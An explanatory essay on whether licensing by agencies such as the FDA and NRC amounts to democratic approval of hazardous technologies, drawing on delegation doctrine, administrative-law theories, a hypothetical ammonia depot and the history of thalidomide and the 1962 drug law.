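# Agency Licensing as Democratic Approval of Hazardous Technologies

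## What a licensing agency does and whom it acts for

Under licensing, or premarket approval, nobody may sell, build or run a certain kind of product or facility until a public body approves it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision for new drugs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for nuclear reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft designs. Congress passes a general law that forbids the product without a licence and leaves each decision to unelected agency officials. It hardly ever votes on a particular drug, reactor or aircraft. In 2023, senators and AI executives proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

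A licence for a hazardous technology permits one party to put others at risk. The technology's risk bearers, the people who would be harmed if it failed, may number in the millions, and most of them never hear about the application. Because nobody can ask them all, an agency decides instead. The usual defence of its decision is that the agency acts for the public, under authority that derives from the public's votes. The strength of that defence depends on the wording of the statute, who can dismiss officials, and who produced the evidence.

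### Technology as an experiment on society

The settled practice in medicine is to ask people before exposing them to unknown harm. In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued that engineers experiment too, on society at large, and that informed consent should govern their work as it governs clinical trials. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little operating experience with it to readily judge its benefits and risks on that basis. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a bridge of a known design. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

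Laboratory tests reduce the unknowns but don't remove them. Van de Poel builds on the "control dilemma" David Collingridge described in 1980: while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows its social effects, and by the time those effects are clear, society depends on it too heavily to change it easily. A licensing agency usually has to decide while the technology is still new.

Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. According to *Editors’ Overview*, the introduction to a collection of articles on experiments and new technologies, Peter Kroes argues that control, in the scientific sense, loses its meaning when a whole social system is under study. He may well be right about the word, but the moral problem remains and arguably gets worse, since people exposed to an uncontrolled process have at least as strong a claim to a say as people in a controlled one.

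Van de Poel thinks individual consent is the wrong way to give them that say. Those who introduce a technology often cannot identify everyone it may affect. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. A patient in a trial usually bears the risk alone, but a nuclear meltdown affects a whole district, so nobody can honour both one resident's consent and a neighbour's refusal. For a very new technology, the information a rational person would want before consenting may not exist yet.

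Martin and Schinzinger recognized part of this problem and proposed consent by proxy, in which a group representing many people "of like interests, concerns, and exposure to risk" consents for them once understandable information has been widely shared. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. If so, any one member can still veto the decision. If a majority is enough, the outcome may be fair, but it is doubtful that it still counts as consent. The same objection applies to every agency licence, because a resident who opposed a reactor and was overruled has not consented to it.

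Van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions, derived from four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respect for autonomy, and justice). The eleventh is approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". The others include exhausting safer ways of learning about the risks, monitoring, being able and willing to stop, scaling up gradually, letting the people exposed influence the experiment and withdraw from it, protecting the vulnerable, and compensating for irreversible harm. He includes several of these because majority approval alone could allow a few people to be sacrificed for the many. He treats all sixteen as presumptions that stronger moral reasons can override, and he leaves open which bodies count as democratically legitimized.

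FDA approval lets a doctor offer a drug, but the patient can still refuse it. A household near a licensed reactor can only move away or put up with it. A reactor licence therefore takes the place of the individual consent that still follows a drug licence, and a decision that replaces consent needs much more democratic backing.

### From the ballot to the licence

In the American system, an agency's democratic backing is supposed to come from delegation, in which a legislature grants the agency the power to make binding decisions under a statute. Political theorists disagree about whether delegation is enough to make an agency's approval democratic. Either way, authority passes through several people or institutions, and each can use it for purposes other than those it was granted for.

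A licensing agency's authority starts with voters, who choose a president and members of Congress based on many issues. Almost nobody votes on the basis of reactor safety. The electorate also differs from the group that bears the risk. Residents of a town beside a power plant are a tiny share of the national electorate, and children and later generations have no vote.

Congress then writes an enabling statute, the law that creates the agency's power and states the standard it must apply. Legislators who cannot agree on how much risk to allow can settle on a vague standard and let the agency take the blame later. They can also leave the statute unchanged for decades while the technology changes.

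The president nominates and the Senate confirms the official or commissioners who head the agency. Their authority can fail if the president has too little control over them or too much. For most of the past century, statutes let the president remove the heads of independent agencies only for cause. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that this cut the agencies off from any elected branch, so voters had no one to hold responsible for them. The Supreme Court largely ended this protection in June 2026. An agency head whom the president can dismiss at will answers to an elected politician, but the threat of dismissal may also lead that head to sign a safety finding that the evidence does not support.

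Staff reviewers, such as pharmacologists, reactor engineers and statisticians, do most of the judging. They work largely from evidence that the applicant produced and paid for. They may lack the time or expertise to test it, and when they do test it, a superior may overrule them. A licence can also become outdated when doctors prescribe a drug to patients unlike those in the trials, a plant ages, or the licence holder ignores a condition. Without continued monitoring, the product in use may no longer match the one approved on the public's behalf.

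American law gives outsiders two ways to intervene in this process. Under notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and answers the important ones. Under judicial review, a court examines whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed procedure, and gave adequate reasons. Both force the agency to explain its decisions to people it did not choose, although neither lets the public make those decisions.

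### Who has to prove what, and when

Governments also deal with dangerous products in other ways, and most products on sale never needed a licence. The methods differ mainly in who carries the burden of proof and when.

| Method | Burden of proof | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The applicant must satisfy the agency that the product meets the statutory standard | Before sale or operation |
| General safety standards | The agency must show that a firm broke a published rule | Usually once the product is in use |
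| Disclosure | The firm must state the hazards; the buyer judges whether to accept them | At purchase |
| Liability | The injured person must show harm, its cause and usually a fault or defect | After the harm |

In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, a 1961 case about a reactor under construction, the U.S. Supreme Court read the Atomic Energy Act as setting out a step-by-step procedure. A company first gets a construction permit, then builds, then applies for a licence to operate. Before granting that licence, the agency must make a positive finding that operation will adequately protect the public. Under such a rule, doubt counts against the applicant, whereas in a lawsuit over an injury it counts against the person who was hurt.

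Liability imposes no burden until something goes wrong, and it gives the firm, which knows its product best, a reason to be careful. It works badly when damages would exceed everything the firm owns, when victims cannot trace an illness to its source, or when money is no remedy. Disclosure helps buyers but does not protect neighbours who may be harmed by a product they didn't buy. General standards are hard to write for a product that nobody has used before, because the people writing them must know in advance what to require. The case for licensing is strongest under these conditions, though licensing delays every applicant, including those whose products are safe.

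The methods also combine. An approved drug carries a warning label, its factory must meet manufacturing standards, and injured patients can sometimes sue.

### How much Congress may hand over

Article I of the Constitution vests "all legislative Powers" in Congress, and the Supreme Court reads that as barring Congress from delegating them. Congress may still leave discretion to those who carry out its laws if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that comes from a 1928 tariff case, *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*. Under *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), this means Congress must make clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority, with standards that let courts and the public check whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give fuller guidance for a power that affects the whole national economy than for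 a narrow technical question.

Courts almost always uphold statutes challenged under the nondelegation doctrine. The *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has used it to strike down legislation only twice, both times in 1935. The two cases, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* and *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, concerned provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. The provision in *Panama Refining* let the president ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave no standard for when he should do so. The provision in *Schechter* let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries.

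The 2025 case was about telephone subsidies, but its reasoning also applies to licensing. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications carriers to fund service for rural areas, low-income customers, schools and libraries. The FCC set the contribution for the first quarter of 2022 at 25.2% of the relevant revenue. A nonprofit, Consumers' Research, objected that Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress did not need to. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling, and that the statute spells out whom the money must serve and with what kind of service. She added that words can limit an agency tightly, and that a numerical limit can leave it with boundless power if Congress sets the number high enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent,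 found the words too vague to bind anyone and, as the *Harvard Law Review* reports, called the Court's efforts in this area "feeble".

The lower court also worried about the FCC's reliance on a private company for the projections behind its rate. The judges thought this second layer of delegation hid from voters whether Congress, the FCC or the company was responsible. The Supreme Court replied that private parties may make recommendations so long as the agency keeps the final decision. That settles the constitutional question, but the lower court's worry that voters lose track of who decided what still seems fair, and it also applies to a licensing agency that relies on an applicant's own tests.

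Courts now limit delegated power more by reading statutes closely than by striking them down. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, again by six to three, that an emergency-powers law allowing the president to "regulate … importation" did not authorise his sweeping tariffs, which had raised more than $200 billion (The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026). For licensing, this means that Congress may delegate in broad terms, but an official can forbid something only if a statute grants that power.

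### "Safe and effective", "adequate protection"

American drug law requires an applicant to show that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. No drug is harmless, so "safe" has to mean safe enough, given the disease and the alternatives. A cancer treatment can qualify despite damage to healthy tissue that would disqualify a headache pill. Congress did not specify how many cases of liver failure a given benefit is worth, so FDA reviewers decide that drug by drug.

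The standard for reactors is "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", which the Atomic Energy Act does not define. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, examined its meaning in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The dispute concerned "backfitting", the NRC's practice of ordering changes to plants it has already licensed. A 1985 rule let the agency weigh costs against safety, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the Act never allows this.

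The court found two tiers in the statute. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and impose it, without regard to cost. But adequate protection "is not absolute protection". Above that level, the agency may, but need not, require further improvements, and it can use a strict cost-benefit analysis to decide. The court threw out the rule because it let the NRC consider costs when defining adequate protection. The statute therefore determines when the NRC may consider costs, but Congress left the agency to decide how likely an accident may be before protection stops being adequate.

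### Two ways to be wrong, and capture

A licensor can approve something that harms people, or it can block something that would have helped them. Pressure to avoid one mistake tends to push it towards the other. Harmful approvals draw more attention because their victims can be identified and can hire lawyers. When a drug is delayed by two years, often no one can identify the people it would have saved, not even their families.

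The NRC's backfitting policy was criticized as both too lax and too wasteful. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that an earlier version of the rule had not made the agency systematically consider whether ageing plants needed improvement. In 1985 the head of the NRC's own regulatory reform task force reported that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some instances may have made plants less safe. The D.C. Circuit recounts both criticisms. They are compatible because an agency without a consistent method can be lax at one plant and wasteful at another.

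Regulatory capture is an agency's drift towards serving the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because reviewers talk to applicants every week and almost never to the people who bear the risk, they depend on company data, and some of them hope to work for the companies later. Procedures can also favour the industry. The NRC's 1986 instructions for backfitting let a plant's owner appeal at each stage of the staff's decision but made no provision for public comment at any stage.

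One-sided access of this kind is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove capture, because an agency can side with a company when the company is right. To show capture, a critic needs evidence that the agency repeatedly departs from what its statute and the facts support, in ways that favour the industry. Such decisions can be too strict as well as too lax, since established firms can also profit when an agency keeps a newcomer's product off the market. To outsiders, that strictness may look like caution.

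## Theories of why agency approval can be democratic

A court can decide whether Congress lawfully gave an agency the power to license reactors, but not whether a licence deserves to count as the public's own decision. Theorists have given at least six reasons why it might: the officials carried out Congress's instructions, knew more than anyone else, heard everyone affected, followed an elected president's direction, gave good reasons in public, or kept their distance from every interested party. American lawyers reached most of these answers one at a time, usually after deciding that an earlier one had failed.

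### Instructions and expertise

In the oldest theory, Congress makes the political choice and writes it into a statute, the agency applies the statute to the facts, and courts intervene when the agency departs from it. Richard Stewart called this the "transmission belt" model in his 1975 article *The Reformation of American Administrative Law*. Under this model, an official who licenses a pump only checks whether it meets the standard in the statute.

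Stewart thought the model fitted few modern statutes, because most leave the agency to choose between competing aims. Seidenfeld (1992), in *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State*, adds that agencies reshape even clear instructions. In 1970 Congress required workplaces to keep toxic substances at the lowest feasible levels. Strict enforcement could cost from several million to twenty million dollars per cancer death prevented. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration avoided these costs by never starting proceedings on many of the substances, which was not what Congress had voted for.

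A defender of the model can still make the weaker claim that an instruction can bind officials without dictating every result. For example, the rule that a drug must work keeps useless drugs off the market whatever the FDA's reviewers prefer. This is true, but it doesn't justify the choices reviewers make within the limits an instruction sets, and a licence for a hazardous product nearly always depends on such a choice.

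James Landis, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, justified agencies' choices by their officials' expertise. In *The Administrative Process* (1938), he argued that good regulation takes knowledge people acquire only by supervising an industry day after day. He thought officials would set detailed standards better "in the comparative quiet of a conference room" than legislators would in a crowded chamber, and he trusted the officials' professional spirit to restrain them. Seidenfeld identifies the democratic assumption behind this view, which is that everybody would agree with the agency's decision if they had its information and training.

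But well-informed people still disagree about what matters. Seidenfeld's example is the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters to serve "the public convenience, interest or necessity". For decades it required them to air conflicting views on public issues, and knowledge of radio engineering could not have settled whether it should. The commission's independence did not keep party politics out either. When newspapers competed for television licences during Eisenhower's presidency, no Republican paper lost to a Democratic one. Martin Shapiro, in *Predicting Future Administrative Law* (*Regulation*, 1982), used the word "technocracy" for the result when Congress gives power to such agencies and courts also defer to them.

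Expertise is easier to defend as a basis for an agency's scientific findings than for its value judgments. Kagan (2001) wrote in *Presidential Administration* that agency experts have "neither democratic warrant nor special competence" to make value judgments, but she saw no good reason for a president to override purely scientific findings. Reviewers can estimate how often a valve will fail, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how many failures the neighbours should accept. Kagan also notes that experts and the public often rank dangers differently, and that scholars dispute whether this is because the public has its facts wrong or holds different values. If the difference lies in values, an agency that follows its experts overrules the public on a question the experts have no special standing to decide.

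### Hearing the people affected

Stewart described how courts had, by the 1970s, let more groups into agency proceedings and made officials consider what those groups said, so that procedure replaced the bargaining that Congress had left unfinished. Seidenfeld connects this to pluralism, the theory that democratic government divides benefits among groups according to the preferences they already hold. An agency can follow those preferences more closely than Congress because it deals with one subject all year and doesn't need majorities in two chambers.

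Organized groups can benefit greatly from this. In 1977, environmentally minded legislators joined with members from eastern states that mined high-sulphur coal to amend the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency could read their amendments as requiring power plants to install scrubbers, with no reward for burning cleaner western coal instead. After much internal debate, the agency seemed to conclude that a scrubber rule wasn't worth its cost and might even harm the environment. It still adopted essentially that rule, and electricity customers paid for it.

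Seidenfeld cites research suggesting that only the best-funded and most focused groups try to influence policy through costly agency proceedings. Stewart himself doubted that courts could determine which interests should be represented or how much weight each should have. Unlike legislators, the officials who make the final bargain never face these groups in an election.

One reply is to make access to agencies fairer. Seidenfeld wants Congress to require public involvement while an agency is still forming its policy, and to make legislators and White House staff disclose all their dealings with agency personnel. Paying for an expert to work for the neighbours would also help. These measures would make hearings fairer, but they would not settle how an official should weigh a town's fear against a region's electricity bills.

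### An elected president in charge

Kagan's solution was to put the president visibly in charge. She argued that voters can then see who is responsible for what an agency does, and that a president who needs national support has reason to consider the general public as well as the loudest group. She preferred Bill Clinton's methods to Ronald Reagan's because Clinton issued public directives to agencies and announced their actions as his own, whereas Reagan's staff usually tried to hide their influence over rules.

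She argues that the president has stronger ties to the national majority than the career staff, interest groups and congressional committees that would otherwise be in control. She does not treat an election victory as proof that voters support any particular rule, and she writes that presidents' claims to such a mandate often have "a tinny timbre".

Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) objects that White House control can override both the agency's expertise and the law Congress passed. Kagan partly agrees, since she thinks presidents are more likely than agencies to stretch a statute. She relies on courts to stop them, as the Supreme Court did in 2000 when it struck down the FDA's tobacco regulation, one of Clinton's best-known initiatives. Mashaw and Berke later tested the theory against immigration policy, climate policy and the restructuring of agencies under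 Barack Obama and in Donald Trump's first years, and disagreed with those who defend strong presidential control as effective and democratically legitimate.

Kagan defends presidential direction of general rules but reaches a different conclusion about adjudication, in which an agency decides a particular party's case. This raises a further difficulty for licensing, because American law classes the grant of a licence as adjudication. Pierce (2026) points out that Kagan gave adjudication only a few paragraphs, but her reason for caution about prosecutions also applies to licences, since personal favours and vendettas are the greatest danger when a decision concerns one person or firm. On her account, a president may tell an agency how cautious to be about all reactors but has a much weaker claim to choose which company gets a licence. Voters could hardly police that choice because, as Kagan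 accepts, any single regulatory issue plays a small part in how they judge a president.

### Reasons in public

Seidenfeld's own theory is civic republicanism, which holds that citizens should deliberate about the common good and may change their minds in the process. On this view, a decision is democratic if it results from reasoning that considers everyone's values, including those of people outside the mainstream. He argues that Congress is poorly suited to such deliberation, citing a finding that in 1977 members spent an average of eleven minutes a day studying legislation. Judges have time to reason but are too far removed from ordinary citizens. Agencies fall somewhere between the two. They have professional staff and must explain their decisions, and both courts and politicians oversee them.

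In a 1985 passage that Seidenfeld quotes, the law professor Jerry Mashaw wrote that administrative law obliges officials to operate "with a modicum of explanation and participation of the affected interests". Mashaw later argued that by giving reasons, officials treat people as able to judge them rather than as mere objects of power. In *Democratic Autonomy*, Richardson argues that legislatures delegate more than narrow technical questions to agencies, which also settle what the public's aims should be. He therefore wants citizens to share in that reasoning. In *Selected works in Political Philosophy*, he describes the central demand of *Democratic Autonomy* as reasonable compromise through fair deliberation that aims at the truth.

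*Is Bureaucracy Compatible with Democracy?* (2009) also presents an objection from Richardson's work, which is that officials have more power over specific decisions than the average citizen, and this inequality may be undemocratic even when the results are good. Seidenfeld concedes that officials free from immediate political pressure may serve powerful groups or their own idea of the common good. He answers that courts, Congress and the president can all review agency decisions, and that courts should test whether the agency's reasoning is persuasive.

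His favourite success is the special commission that closed military bases in the United States. Nearly everyone agreed in the late 1980s that some bases should close, but Congress could not close any because too many members had one in their district. The commission closed them after weighing efficiency, defence needs and the economic damage to the towns, and the country may well have been better off. But it succeeded by taking the decision away from the representatives of the places that stood to lose, and the theory does not require those places to have found the commission's reasons convincing.

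### Distance from politics

In *Democracy as Impartiality* (2010), the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon argues that electoral democracies rest on the fictions that the majority is the whole people and that one day's vote covers a whole term of government. He concludes that an institution can earn a different kind of democratic legitimacy if no party or group controls it. He traces this kind of institution to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to keep party politics out of railway regulation.

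Rosanvallon describes features that help an independent body stay impartial. It has several members, usually five to ten, who argue before they vote. They serve fixed terms that end at different times, and nobody can remove them, so they are free to be ungrateful to whoever appointed them. He adds that independence is not enough, because a member who takes orders from no one can still be biased. An impartial body must also consider every relevant fact and pay particular attention to citizens who have trouble making themselves heard.

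Of the three American licensors in this history, only the NRC has such a structure, with five commissioners. The FDA and the FAA each have a single head. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the president's power to remove officials, even a commission has this kind of independence mostly when the president chooses to respect it.

Many democrats distrust approval by impartial officials because citizens cannot vote those officials out. Yang argues that insulating officials from voters undermines freedom from domination, meaning freedom from a power that people cannot control. In *Unelected Power* (2023), Paul Tucker, a former central banker, shares some of this worry. He complains that too much government power lies in unelected hands and proposes principles for when a legislature may delegate it. According to a review of the book in The American Interest, also titled *Unelected Power*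 (2018), the legislature should set a clear goal that it can monitor, plan how to monitor it, and object publicly when the agency fails. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker says the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau falls short because one person holds too much power under vague and conflicting aims.

Much licensing law would be hard to reconcile with those principles because it leaves the agency to balance goals such as a drug's safety and its effectiveness. Tucker would probably have Congress rank the goals. Insulating officials from politics is much more appropriate when they apply such a ranking than when they have to create it themselves.

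### The case against broad delegation

Some critics think these theories excuse a delegation of lawmaking power that should stop. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that vague statutes had turned government into bargaining between officials and organized groups, and he wanted courts to require clear rules in statutes again. David Schoenbrod, a law professor, argued in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that legislators use delegation to take credit for popular goals while agencies take the blame for the costs. Philip Hamburger goes further in *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014), comparing binding agency rules to the power English kings once claimed to make law without Parliament. He believes the Constitution was meant to rule out that power.

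Schoenbrod's charge is hard to dismiss, and some supporters of delegation accept its premise. Tucker says in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that Congress has powerful incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. The critics' remedy is also plausible for licensing. Congress could not judge every reactor design, but it could vote on the highest yearly chance of a deadly accident that a licence may allow.

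Defenders reply that a vague statute can be a democratic choice. A majority may agree that a danger needs controlling but disagree about how much, or may expect the facts to change faster than it can pass laws. Seidenfeld warns that a ban on broad delegation would often leave Congress unable to act even when everyone preferred some change to none. Mashaw argues that delegation can bring policy closer to the voters, because agencies change course when the country elects a new president. Kagan thinks he overstated how much presidents control, but she also thinks politics limits delegation. She cites the most extensive study she knew of, which found that Congress granted agencies significantly less discretion in the 1980s, when Reagan was claiming more power over them.

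Whether a statute is deliberately vague depends on its history. If legislators debated a numerical limit on risk and decided to leave it to the agency, the public can at least hold them accountable for that decision. A decades-old phrase has much weaker democratic backing when an agency extends it to a technology its drafters never imagined. Congress can amend the old law, but its failure to do so may reflect only deadlock.

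### Binding people who never agreed

Even where one of these theories succeeds, it explains only why people should respect a decision they opposed, and cannot show that they agreed to it. Legitimacy is an institution's right to make decisions that bind others, while consent is a person's own agreement. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing its risks gives up some grounds for complaint. A resident who lost the argument over a chemical plant may have a duty not to sabotage it, but keeps every ground for complaint and can still demand warnings, compensation after an accident and a fresh decision if the evidence changes. If the government describes its licence as the residents' consent, residents who make these demands appear to be going back on an agreement.

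Van de Poel objected that requiring everyone's consent gives each person a veto, and a veto binds other people too. Seidenfeld observes that even a unanimity requirement is coercive, since failing to act keeps a status quo that some people oppose. Rejecting a drug, for example, keeps it from every patient who would have taken it.

Majority approval, the usual substitute, is most persuasive when the voters share the risk and today's losers have a real chance of winning next time. Aircraft licensing comes close to this, because legislators and their voters fly too. A hazardous plant may not, since the same small town can bear the danger for decades while people elsewhere enjoy the benefits. Its residents could all vote against the plant in every election and change nothing. People without a vote, such as foreigners across a nearby border, are not even counted as opponents.

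In such cases a majority's authorization is necessary, but van de Poel's other conditions imply that it is not enough. The law should also limit the risk to any one person. The adequate-protection rule for reactors partly does this, though the agency sets the level of protection. Someone should be assigned to represent people without votes, and the beneficiaries should pay for the harm they impose. These conditions might stop useful projects, but they need not amount to a veto, because a government can meet most of them by moving the plant, making it safer or paying more.

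### Six questions and one licence

Suppose a company wants to store ammonia for fertilizer beside a town of 4,000 people. The depot would save two million households $10 a year each on food. A 1974 statute requires such a depot to have a licence and be "reasonably safe". The licensing agency's reviewers check the company's figures and agree that the chance of a major leak is one in a thousand each year, or about 3% over thirty years. A leak would kill about 400 people, so each resident has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying from one each year.

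At the hearing, the company brings a dozen engineers. The residents, who cannot afford any, propose a costlier site away from homes. The president then publicly orders the head of the agency, whom he can dismiss, to approve the depot. She approves it and does not mention the other site in her written decision.

| Theory | Question to put to any licence | Answer for the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature's instructions | Did Congress itself decide how much risk is acceptable? | Barely; "reasonably safe" could cover one in a thousand or one in a million |
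| Expertise | Did competent people check the evidence, and did they stop where the science stopped? | Yes on the chance of a leak; nobody's expertise settles whether the town should accept it |
| Affected interests | Could the people at risk take part with something like the applicant's resources? | No |
| Elected president | Did an elected leader openly take responsibility? | Yes, though Kagan would object to an order about a single licence |
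| Public reasoning | Did the agency answer the best objection with reasons the losers could examine? | No; it ignored the other site |
| Impartiality | Could the decision-maker have refused without fear or favour? | No |

The president's order strengthens the case that the depot's approval was democratic under one theory and weakens it under another. Voters can now blame an elected sponsor for the depot, but the agency head can no longer claim to have judged the case impartially. If there had been no order and the head had been safe from dismissal, the head could have claimed impartiality, but voters would have had no elected sponsor to blame.

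The agency could fix other faults without changing the result. It could pay for the residents' engineers and explain why the second site was not worth the money. It might point out that the depot saves $20 million a year and causes 0.4 expected deaths a year, which is $50 million saved for each expected death. Defenders of participation and public reasoning would then have much less to object to. But the residents would still face the same risk, for a saving that goes almost entirely to other people, and none of the six theories would give them the right to refuse that risk.

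## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States without government approval. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company sent the FDA evidence that its drug was safe and waited 60 days. Officials could extend the wait to 180 days, but if they raised no objection, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, who became an FDA medical officer in 1960, recalled that at least one drug had gone on sale by default, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects*.

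Congress passed the 1938 Act after a mass poisoning. The S. E. Massengill Company had dissolved sulfanilamide, an anti-infection drug, in a toxic solvent without testing the mixture, and 107 people died. The company's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions in alcohol, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The new law made companies submit safety evidence before selling a drug, but the FDA had to find any flaws in that evidence before a deadline. By 1962 the agency had received 13,000 applications, according to FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

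### Kelsey and the thalidomide application

Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month when she received an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill. More than 20 countries already allowed it, and doctors there also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. West Germans were taking a million doses a day.

The application relied largely on doctors' testimonials, and Kelsey wanted proper trials. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose thalidomide patients had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet. She wrote to Merrell in May that the burden of proof lay with the applicant, and that the company seemed to have known about the nerve damage without disclosing it. She also asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, complained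 to her superior that her letter was "somewhat libelous", but her superior backed her.

In September Murray was still pressing for a date, hoping to have the pills on sale by Christmas, according to a memo by Kelsey that appears in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019). Kelsey refused the application four times for lack of data, and each new submission restarted the review period. While the fifth submission was pending, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or malformed limbs, and Merrell withdrew the application.

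According to UChicago Medicine, about 8,000 such babies were born worldwide, and another 5,000 to 7,000 may have died in the womb. The FDA later found 17 cases in the United States. Ten involved pills that Merrell had given to 1,267 doctors for an "investigational" trial. The 1938 Act barely regulated such trials.

Kelsey first refused thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe. She did not yet know that it caused birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her as saying of Merrell, "The responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs." The law at the time let her demand proof, but a single missed deadline would have put thalidomide in American pharmacies, and a superior who gave in to Murray might have done the same.

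### How an inquiry into prices produced a safety law

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. Witnesses told his subcommittee that companies made small changes to existing drugs, patented the results and promoted them to doctors with exaggerated claims. The doctors did not pay for the drugs, so they had little reason to be sceptical. Kefauver wanted the government to check whether new drugs worked so that patients would stop overpaying for ones that didn't, but he could not get enough support.

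In 1962 Senator Kefauver's staff found the record of Kelsey's dealings with Merrell and leaked it to *The Washington Post*, which published the story on 15 July. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal on 7 August. According to the FDA, both houses passed the Drug Amendments unanimously on 2 October. Eight days later Kennedy signed the Act, which did not control prices.

Congress used a drug safety disaster to pass a rule about effectiveness, although the old law had kept thalidomide off the American market. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, cites two drug researchers who believed that the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide, because animal tests could easily have missed the danger. That may be true of the effectiveness rule, but the new law also ended approval by default and regulated the distribution of experimental pills, which had caused most of the known American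 thalidomide cases.

Every voting member supported the requirement, which is a strong mandate under the transmission-belt theory. The vote is weaker evidence that Congress had weighed how the requirement would delay some drugs and lead companies to abandon others, because few legislators would have wanted to explain opposing it after the summer's headlines.

### What the 1962 Act required

U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) bars anyone from selling a new drug across state lines unless an approval is in effect. The government must approve the application or offer a hearing within 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees. If it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market, reversing the earlier default.

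The applicant must now also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The Act defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. A well-controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, so that reviewers can separate the drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. Testimonials like Merrell's cannot meet this standard because they lack such a comparison.

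Congress set no limit on how often useless drugs could appear effective in studies. The test of effectiveness is also whether a drug does what its maker claims, so a new drug need not be better or cheaper than an old one. The small variations on existing drugs that Kefauver complained about remained legal as long as they worked.

The Act also required doctors who tested drugs to promise to tell patients about the testing and obtain their consent, with a wide exception for cases where the doctors themselves judged this "not feasible" or against the patients' interests. Outside trials, the Act gave patients no formal part in a drug's approval. Only the applicant could demand a hearing or appeal to a court under the Act.

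### How a drug gets approved today

The current process follows the 1962 design, with later additions.

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trials. If it does nothing, they may begin, so the 1938 default survives at this stage.
2. An institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, must also approve each trial. At least one member must come from outside the sciences, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution.
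3. Phase 1 trials look for safe doses in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Participants must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions.
4. The company submits a new drug application with all its results. FDA doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists check its analyses, and inspectors may visit trial sites and factories. Industry fees help pay for this review and come with target dates for finishing it.
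5. For a difficult application, the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts for advice, usually at a public meeting where anyone can ask to speak. The committee votes, but the FDA can disregard the result.
6. An FDA official approves the drug and its label or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if new evidence turns against it.

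Members of the public take part in steps 2, 3 and 5. Trial participants have the most power, since each can refuse, but they decide only about themselves. The outside members of a review board consider whether a trial is ethical but have no say in whether the drug should be sold. A speaker at an advisory meeting can address that question but has only a few minutes and no vote. Patients with the disease can therefore influence an approval, but nobody can bind the FDA on their behalf.

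### What the law cost, and what it removed

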